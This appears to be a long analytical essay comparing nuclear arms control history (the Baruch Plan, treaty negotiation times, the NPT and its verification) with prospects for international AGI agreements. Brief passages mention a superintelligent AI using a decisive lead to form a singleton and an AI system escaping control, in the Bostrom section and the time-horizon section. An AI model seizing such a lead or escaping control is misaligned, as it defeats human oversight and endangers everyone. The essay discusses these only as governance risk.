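| Step | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up | If the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
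| Survey of raw materials and plants | The location of its mines and laboratories, and the secret of how far it has got | Little | The United States knows where the Soviet programme is and still has its bombs |
| The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants, and members share know-how | Its own route to a bomb | Its hold on the uranium supply, and many technical secrets | The United States still has its bombs, but the Soviet Union has learned how to make them |
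| American bombs go | Nothing more | Its bombs | A hidden Soviet plant could make the Soviet Union the only nuclear power |
| Soviet order: bombs go first | A promise | Its bombs | The United States has disarmed, and the Soviet Union has its laboratories and the larger army |

For the Soviet Union, the danger came at the beginning of the plan, when a survey would have revealed where its atomic facilities were. American military planners did not know, and so had great difficulty choosing targets for an air attack. The Soviet fear of such an attack was reasonable. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

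Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism from inside the government. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were that the Americans didn't know how far its science had progressed or what uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could leave the process early and lose almost nothing.

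The order of the steps matters because the process might stop partway. Suppose the Soviet Union reveals its programme in the first step, the United States gives up its bombs in the third, and there is an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each of the first two. The chance that the United States gives up its bombs is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Dividing the process into more steps can make things worse for the side that makes the first concession. With five possible stopping points and the same chance of passing each, the United States gives up its bombs only about a third of the time. Small steps help if each side gives up something of similar value at each one. That was difficult in 1946, because a state can't make a location secret again once it has revealed it, while the United States could have rebuilt its bombs from what its scientists knew.

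Under the plan, the Americans would have faced their risks later than the Soviets. Sharing technical information could have sped up the Soviet programme, which in 1946 was struggling to build its first experimental reactor. A full exchange would also have revealed how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946 one group of American war planners assumed that the air force had 196, when the country had about seven.

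American officials had trouble agreeing on the order of stages among themselves before they asked the Soviet Union to accept one. The State Department briefly tried to loosen the sequence in its draft for the Moscow conference of December 1945, which allowed the parties to begin one stage before finishing the last. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left important passages about stages out of the version he presented, which upset Truman so much that Byrnes had to put them back.

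Inspectors who could reassure one side might also spy on the other, a problem that also arose in the test-ban talks of 1963. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analyse this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

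### Competing explanations

One view is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever anyone offered him. He committed the Soviet Union fully to building one after August 1945, did not appear to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. But he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either, which makes the Soviet refusal look partly like a response to American policy. Gromyko was speaking forty years after the events, though, and had spent his career defending Soviet diplomacy.

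Others attribute the failure more to the offer itself. In RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, as Hatz reports. There is good evidence that Soviet officials saw it this way. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on the plan, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

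Both explanations could be true, because a ruler determined to have a bomb will also find an unequal offer easy to refuse. We can't tell them apart because Stalin never received a fair offer. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version, which suggests that Baruch's changes did some harm. But the earlier report also had the United States give up its bombs last and did not say when production would stop, so *Pravda* could have asked the same question about it.

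Secrecy and domestic politics made the American offer worse than it might have been. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. From late 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 covered 97 per cent of output. Because the effort was secret, few people could correct him. Carl Shulman later pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe that the Soviet economy was then roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Moscow could afford a bomb if it wanted one badly enough.

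Americans who trusted Groves had little reason to make concessions, because they thought the atomic monopoly they would be giving up would probably last a generation. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 then turned much of the public against sharing anything. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have led to an agreement. They also list a more alarming assessment of Soviet progress among the things that could have made an American attack realistic, so a correct estimate might have led to something much worse than a failed negotiation.

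The offer was also partly for show, though how much so varied among the people involved and over time. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed it could work. By the middle of 1946, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had, and the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and some historians think Baruch designed it as propaganda from the start.

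Zaidi and Dafoe also ask what would have had to be different for international control to succeed. The changes they list are all large, and better drafting is not among them. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, leaving successors who were readier to accept a junior place in the world. The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. Their leaders might have been far more worried about an arms race, or the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

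### Does the lesson carry over to AI?

A pessimist would draw the lesson that radical control failed even under conditions that were in some ways very good. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, the countries concerned had just won a war as allies, and governments rather than companies controlled the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI lacks most of these advantages. Private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its accident risks are harder to picture. They also note that additional nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a state has enough to survive an attack and retaliate. AI has no obvious equivalent to that point, so a leading state might find it even harder to stop.

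In other respects, 1946 was a bad year for an agreement. The two governments had opposed economic systems and did not know much about each other, and only one had atomic bombs. Without satellites, nearly all checking required people on the ground. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers were better informed about each other and less locked into conflict than in 1946. The phrase "even under the best conditions" is therefore too strong. Using it also means generalizing from a single case, which Zaidi and Dafoe warn against because one large shock could have changed the outcome.

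Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson that agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships. Stalin's dislike of inspectors supports this, because openness could have threatened his hold on the country as well as his bomb programme. But democracy caused difficulties too. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress, and public alarm about spies helped end American support. The Soviet Union also signed many arms treaties after Stalin's death, while still a dictatorship.

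The first reply to the pessimist is that the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, made it official policy to propose putting a whole industry under international ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win serious support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Hatz thinks the precedent is useful even though the plan failed, because it makes similar ideas respectable. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, for example, have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for advanced AI.

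Support for international control was not very deep. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his main appeal for it just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retiring made this easier, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk, and they suggest that advocates look for officials who are about to leave office. Truman lost interest after a few months as Soviet foreign policy alarmed him. A coalition like this can produce an impressive proposal and still fall apart before anyone has to make a concession.

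The other half of the reply is that a better offer might have succeeded. The United States asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States kept its weapons, which was fairly clearly a bad offer for the Soviets. The history does not show that Stalin would have accepted a good one, and Zaidi and Dafoe's list of counterfactuals suggests that he would not have. But because his refusal of those terms is weak evidence about how a rival would answer more equal ones, the Baruch Plan gives less support than it seems to for the premise that rivals will not accept limits while one of them is ahead.

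Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Mahmood describes American policymakers who want to extend their country's AI lead over China before they negotiate. They would start from much the same position as Baruch. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast Baruch's failure with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. They do not expect a broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean for it.

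An AGI agreement would also face the sequencing problem, perhaps in a harder form. A country behind in AI might have to reveal its data centres before the leader gave up anything. The leader's last step might then be to delete its most capable models, but a trained model is a set of files, so an inspector can't easily confirm that no copy survives.

### Bostrom and the American monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he asked whether a group with a decisive lead in AI would use it to form a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order. His nearest historical parallel was the American nuclear monopoly. The United States could have threatened to bomb any Soviet nuclear programme, as some prominent intellectuals urged. It could also have given up its monopoly in exchange for a strong United Nations with no veto and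 sole control of nuclear weapons. Bostrom treated the Baruch Plan as a version of this second option, and thought Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted.

Bostrom did not conclude that agreement on AI is impossible. He listed reasons why a human organisation might hesitate to use a decisive lead, including uncertainty, the cost of a takeover and disagreement among its members. He argued that a superintelligent AI might have fewer such reasons.

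The American nuclear monopoly was never a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, so we learn little from it about what a government would do if it could easily disarm its rivals. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American public was tired of war, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack violated American principles. But the United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, had demobilised much of its army, and did not know where to aim. An attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe.

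### The campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

Some campaigners have taken the failed plan as a model. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) presents a group, launched in December 2024, that wants a powerful federal organisation of states to manage the gravest risks of AI and share the benefits fairly. Guerreschi blames the usual way of making treaties for the failures since 1946. The coalition would replace it with a constituent assembly, a time-limited convention of states like the one that wrote the American constitution in 1787. China, the United States and other powerful states would have more weight in the assembly and a larger share of the wealth from AI.

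At that stage Guerreschi thought that relying on China and the United States to define the treaty would not work, because other countries would not obey strict rules they had no part in making. The coalition's later "Deal of the Century" initiative depends much more on the two powers. Guerreschi says the group privately approaches people who might influence Trump on AI, such as JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon, hoping they will press him to champion a treaty. A 356-page memo explains the strategy.

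If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about why the original plan failed, a better procedure would probably not have saved it. The American states of 1787 were already members of a confederation, and none of them had a weapon that could destroy the others. Giving the strongest states more voting weight may persuade them to attend, but it also revives the argument about the veto, since a state with enough votes to protect itself can block its own punishment. The coalition's emphasis on sharing wealth is more promising, because the economic value of AI is already clear, whereas Baruch offered the Soviet Union access to peaceful atomic energy when nobody knew what it was worth. Naming the campaign after Baruch's plan is an odd choice, since the campaign needs China's support and the Soviet Union distrusted the original.

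ControlAI, another campaign group, sees the same history as a reason to go more slowly. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats the Baruch Plan as a warning that states resist giving up sovereignty, and prefers the example of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The proposals in those talks were much less demanding than Baruch's, and each side could do most of its checking from a distance. The talks produced their first agreements in 1972, twenty-six years after Baruch's speech.

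## How long did nuclear treaties take?

Negotiating a nuclear treaty often took much less time than the gap between Hiroshima and the treaty. Some negotiations took less than three years, and New START took less than one. People who think limits on AGI would come too late usually count from Hiroshima, which correctly gives eighteen years for the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### When the clock starts

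The table covers the main treaties except the NPT. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, restricted defences against such missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I cut long-range arsenals, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would extend the existing ban on nuclear explosions to those underground.

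| Treaty | Signed | Since the first bombs | Since an early serious proposal | Since talks opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 years | 9 years (Nehru, 1954) | nearly 5 years (1958) |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | May 1972 | 27 years | 8 years (Johnson, 1964) | 2½ years (1969) |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | 42 years | 8 years (NATO, 1979) | 6 years (1981) |
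| START I | July 1991 | 46 years | 9 years (Reagan, 1982) | 9 years (1982) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 51 years | 42 years (Nehru, 1954) | under 3 years (1994) |
| New START | April 2010 | 65 years | 1 year (Obama and Medvedev, 2009) | under 1 year (2009) |

Choosing the first serious proposal takes some judgement. Measuring every treaty from the Baruch Plan in 1946 would give times almost as long as measuring from Hiroshima.

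Counting from 1945 makes the later treaties look slower than they were. Countries could not have limited intermediate-range missiles in 1950, because none had a significant number of them. The SS-20, the Soviet missile that caused the most concern, entered service in 1976, eleven years before the INF Treaty. Counting from 1945 is even more misleading for New START, which replaced START I after it had expired.

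Counting from the opening of talks can understate how long a treaty took, because governments often begin formal talks only when they already want an agreement and have some idea of its terms. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took under three years to negotiate partly because diplomats had already been arguing about test bans for forty years. A list of signed treaties also leaves out the talks that failed. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop numbers in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement.

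A treaty may also take years to enter into force after it is signed. START I did not take effect until December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and several have refused, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. Baker (2023) judged in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the test ban was not on track to enter into force.

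None of these intervals fits AGI exactly. If a treaty has to come before AGI is invented, there is no equivalent of the delay after Hiroshima. The closest comparison is the time from the first serious warnings to an agreement. For nuclear weapons that was about nineteen years, from Niels Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt in 1944 to the test ban in 1963.

### How the arsenals grew in the meantime

The world's nuclear stockpile doubled about nine times between 1947 and 1959, or once every sixteen months. It had passed 30,000 weapons by the time of the Partial Test Ban and peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

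The global stockpile doubled more than ten times between 1947 and the first treaty in 1963, and only a little more than once between 1963 and its peak. This supports the sceptics better than the number of years does, because it suggests that governments began to accept limits when they already had more weapons than they could easily use. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, before there was any limit on it.

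The early treaties did not stop nuclear stockpiles from growing. SALT I capped launchers, not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union kept fitting several warheads to each missile. The Soviet Union also built thousands of short-range weapons that no treaty covered. The total number of warheads was roughly 40,000 when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and it rose by about three-quarters over the next fourteen years.

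The later treaties came with very large reductions. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of bilateral agreements for them, though the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for keeping so many weapons. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war after 1945, and states were able to correct the excess decades later. This precedent is much less reassuring to someone who expects the first uncontrolled AGI to be fatal, because that would leave no chance for a later correction.

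### What made agreement possible

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed the test ban, after final negotiations in Moscow that took less than two weeks. The idea for the treaty predated the crisis. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. Fear seems to have made leaders more willing to accept something that diplomats had already worked out.

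Satellites removed a different obstacle, the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within a decade each side could count the other's missile silos from space. SALT I and the ABM Treaty relied on this ability, and both forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads were on the missile inside a silo, which is one reason SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads.

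The third change was that the Soviet Union caught up. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers in January 1964, the United States was far ahead. Moscow was not interested, since a freeze would have made the American lead permanent. By the time the talks opened in 1969, each side had about a thousand land-based intercontinental missiles, so Moscow could agree to a freeze without accepting inferiority.

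Even with equal numbers of weapons, the two sides needed to agree on what was dangerous. In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin thought it absurd to object to defence. The Soviet government accepted the American view within a few years, and the ABM Treaty depended on that change.

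The INF Treaty shows that parity isn't always necessary. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the treaty as the United States did. It agreed to this under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted foreign inspectors, whom his predecessors had refused.

### What held agreement up

Events that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons caused some of the longest delays. In July 1968, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on strategic arms. On the night of August 20, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the talks. Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, wanted to review American policy first, so negotiations did not open until that November, fifteen months after the invasion.

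The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the US Senate never ratified the treaty. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe, and did not return until 1985.

Some of the delay came from doing things for the first time. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Negotiators finished New START quickly because they inherited definitions and inspection methods from START I, which had taken nine years. An AI treaty would have no such predecessor. Baker suggests that states build a limited verification system for AI early and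 expand its powers once they have the political will. If that worked, some of the slow work on verification would be done before states agreed on limits.

### What has replaced New START?

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump called the proposal a good idea but never formally answered, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

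The United States and Russia may still be keeping to the old limits. Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would observe them as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to think it would. There were also reports of a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed that negotiators had discussed one, but American officials did not. Unspoken restraint of this kind is arms control in a loose sense, but either government can end it at any time.

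The American position makes a quick successor to New START unlikely. The United States wants a treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones New START left out, and it also wants to address China's growing arsenal. China replied in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

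On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on a treaty. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

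The unequal size of the arsenals is a large part of the difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in 2023, the Russian at about 4,600 and the Chinese at more than 600, with China on pace to pass 1,000 by 2030. (News reports often give more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, probably because they include retired warheads.) Lewis proposes limiting missiles and bombers instead of warheads, with each country pledging to deploy no more than 700, the old New START ceiling. By his count, the United States last reported 659 and Russia 540, while China has about 492.

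Lewis's plan could take effect almost at once, because nobody would have to dismantle anything and satellites could do the counting. It would do little at first, which Lewis accepts because its purpose is to buy time for talks. Governments might agree just as quickly to a similar pledge on AI, with a ceiling just above the largest existing systems. But long-range missiles take years to build, and AI developers would reach such a ceiling much sooner, so they would soon find out whether governments would enforce it.

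### Bensinger and Belfield

In October 2022, Rob Bensinger and Haydn Belfield argued about how long nuclear treaties took, in the comments under Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). Soares, who led MIRI, had written that whoever built AGI first might have to take a drastic step to prevent others from destroying the world with it, and he wanted them to do so without imposing their own values on the future. He thought a single worldwide AGI project was unattainable but allowed that more modest coordination might succeed.

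Belfield replied on October 14 that planning on such a step was dangerous, and that nobody yet knew how feasible international collaboration was. He favoured studying an agreement between rival states before either deployed advanced AI.

Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered the next day. He expected computing power to become so cheap, and AI methods so efficient, that a consumer would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer. He also thought AI would far surpass the best human scientists soon after matching them. His example was the board game Go, where the best programs took less than a year to go from being unable to beat a professional in a standard game to being unbeatable by any human. He guessed that the gap in science would be one year, or perhaps five.

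Bensinger wrote that most hopes for governance seemed to need more like fifty years. In that time, people would live with human-level AGI, see it cause human-scale accidents, watch governments react badly and then correct themselves, and gradually reach a consensus. He thought humanity could survive the shorter schedules, but not by spending decades building new institutions.

In his reply of October 17, Belfield accepted that individuals might one day be able to build dangerous AI. But he expected major states to be able to do it first, then smaller states and large companies, and individuals last. Governments could follow the same order, starting with an agreement between the major states, then adding non-proliferation agreements, and then regulating companies and individuals. This is a good answer to the claim that restraint needs everyone's consent from the start, but each stage would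 have to be finished before the technology reaches the next group.

Belfield called fifty years "a bit pessimistic" and offered arms control as a comparison. He concluded that two countries could agree on a treaty with monitoring and verification in less than five years. His dates mostly hold up:

- He said New START took about two years. The drafting began in May 2009, by the dates in Wikipedia's *New START*, and the treaty took effect in February 2011, so this is right if one includes ratification. The signing came after less than eleven months.
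- He said Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1968 and states signed it in 1972. Both dates are right, and the interval is three years and eight months. But the convention had no inspections, so it isn't an example of a treaty with verification.
- He dated the ideas behind SALT to around 1960 and the agreement to 1972, which is reasonable but comes to twelve years. He also said the invasion of Czechoslovakia came a day before the talks were supposed to start. In fact the two governments had planned to announce the talks on August 21, and would have opened them some weeks later.

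Belfield claims that such treaties *can* take under five years, and New START and SALT I are enough to establish that. But neither is a very good model for a first AI treaty, because SALT I needed no inspectors and New START reused most of an existing inspection system. INF and START I, which introduced regular on-site inspection of missiles, took six and nine years. SALT I would be the better guide if satellites and power records could verify an AI agreement well enough, but INF and START I would be better guides if inspectors had to enter data centres.

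The two estimates also covered different periods. Bensinger's fifty years included the time needed to recognise the danger and agree on what to do, while Belfield's five covered mainly the negotiation that follows. Belfield more or less conceded this when he compared the AI debate of 2022 to early 1962, when some decision-makers shared the concern but nobody had proposed the agreement. SALT came ten years after 1962, so by his analogy a comparable AI treaty would come in about 2032.

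Bensinger's period of one to five years begins only when AI can match top scientists, and governments can start negotiating before then. A treaty that took ten years could still be ready in time if states started early enough, so the disagreement depends on when AGI arrives as well as on how fast diplomats work.

### Eighteen years in doublings

One way to compare the speed of diplomacy with the speed of AI is to use a model's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

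In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The number of doublings in any period is its length in months divided by 3.6, and each doubling multiplies the horizon by two:

| Period | Doublings | The horizon grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
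| 2 years (New START, by Belfield's count) | 6.7 | about 100 |
| 5 years (Belfield's upper limit) | 16.7 | about 100,000 |
| 18 years (Hiroshima to the Partial Test Ban) | 60 | about a billion billion |

The last row shows the mismatch between the two speeds and is not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Sixty doublings would raise that to several thousand trillion years of work for a skilled person, far longer than the age of the universe. Something would stop the trend, or make the measure meaningless, long before then.

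The figures for even the shorter periods are uncertain. METR earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, which would make the horizon about eleven times longer in two years instead of a hundred. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of an earlier update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. A hundredfold longer horizon also does not mean a hundredfold greater danger, since nobody knows at what horizon, if any, an AI system could escape control.

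By this calculation, AI could advance a great deal during even a short diplomatic delay. The fifteen months between the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the first SALT meeting would allow about four doublings in the length of task AI can complete, from 27 hours to nearly three months of full-time work. Negotiators who began with today's systems in mind might find their terms out of date before they had a draft. The same thing happened more slowly in the 1970s, when multiple warheads made a limit on launchers much less useful.

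A treaty that slowed AI development would also lengthen the doubling time, so the mismatch is greatest while governments are still negotiating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once dealt with this problem by pausing nuclear tests in November 1958, soon after their test-ban talks opened, without any treaty or inspections. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, almost two years before the treaty was ready.

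## Did the nuclear treaties work well enough to copy?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has done better than most experts of the time expected. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no state that joined the treaty without them has built one while still a member. People who want a treaty on AGI often cite this record. Their critics mostly accept it, but point out that the treaty let the strongest states keep their weapons and failed to stop several others from getting them. An equally successful treaty on AGI would leave a handful of states with AGI, and that would not be safe enough if one uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

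### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, but they promise not to hand them to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material.

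In return, the non-nuclear members get a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of help with it. Every member also promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament. DAL, who writes on the forum LessWrong, judges in *On Treaties, Nuclear Weapons, and AI* (2025) that the nuclear states have largely kept the promise about energy and broken the one about disarmament. The American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s, but none of the five has given up its weapons.

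Several industrial countries also feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage, since the nuclear-weapon states' plants were exempt. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by volunteering to let inspectors into their own commercial plants.

Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. The treaty originally had a term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

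### How the treaty is checked and enforced

Most IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, is a form of accounting. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install seals and cameras. They return every month, every three months or every year, depending on the material, to discover anything missing before the state could make it into a bomb.

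Inspectors don't need to measure everything. If a state has taken a little plutonium from 10 of its 100 containers, an inspector who carefully measures 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection rate of 90 to 95 per cent. It considers a theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium significant, though critics think a bomb needs much less.

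This kind of accounting can't find a plant that the state never declared. Since the late 1990s, many members have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice. The IAEA still depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. Even with the protocol, it can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with full safeguards and a protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

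Export controls make a secret programme harder to supply. The treaty forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA can inspect the material. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on stricter rules for sales. These controls also produce evidence of secret programmes, because a state that wants a bomb often has to buy parts abroad, and intelligence agencies watch for the purchases.

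The treaty sets no penalties for a state that breaks it. The IAEA can report the state to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do. DAL therefore argues that the arrangement depends most on the power of the strongest states, above all the United States. In Marginal Revolution's *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty and existential AGI risk* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen likewise attributes much of the treaty's success to American nuclear weapons, conventional forces and influence over SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments.

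In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The IAEA did not notice that this was part of a weapons programme, but the United States did, and it pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase. Washington had unusual influence there because American troops were defending the country. It has much less influence over states it does not protect.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

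On March 21, 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, without success, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There were six in 1970, if one counts Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb. There were seven in 1975, if one also counts India after its 1974 explosion, and only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

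Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* traces Kennedy's numbers to a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. The study named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel as states that might acquire the bomb by 1973, and predicted that many more would follow as costs fell. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the NPT instead.

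It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Japan and West Germany had American protection and might have stayed non-nuclear without it. Kennedy was also forecasting what would happen if diplomacy failed, and he had an interest in making that sound bad. But by a count that Baker cites, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none got one while still a member. That is a fairly good result for an agreement that any member can leave at three months' notice.

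### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while under inspection. In the 1980s it followed the rules at its declared facilities and built secret ones elsewhere, which the IAEA's inspectors were not equipped to find. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, which had begun over Kuwait. DAL argues that the early inspections were too deferential and the ones in the 1990s too intrusive. The later inspectors and the United States demanded so much access that Saddam Hussein refused to comply, although he no longer had an active nuclear programme. The United States invaded in 2003, partly over weapons Iraq did not have.

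South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret without breaking the NPT, because it had not joined. Its government decided in 1989 to dismantle them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. No other state has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The Cold War and apartheid were both ending, so the government had lost most of its reasons for having the bombs. Joining the treaty gave it a respectable way to prove that it had dismantled them.

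The North Korean case is the most discouraging because the inspectors did their job. Soon after they arrived in 1992, they found that the country had extracted more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it took effect. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had already served its notice ten years earlier, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Better verification would not have helped, because other governments had known about the danger for more than a decade and none was willing to fight a war on the Korean peninsula to remove it.

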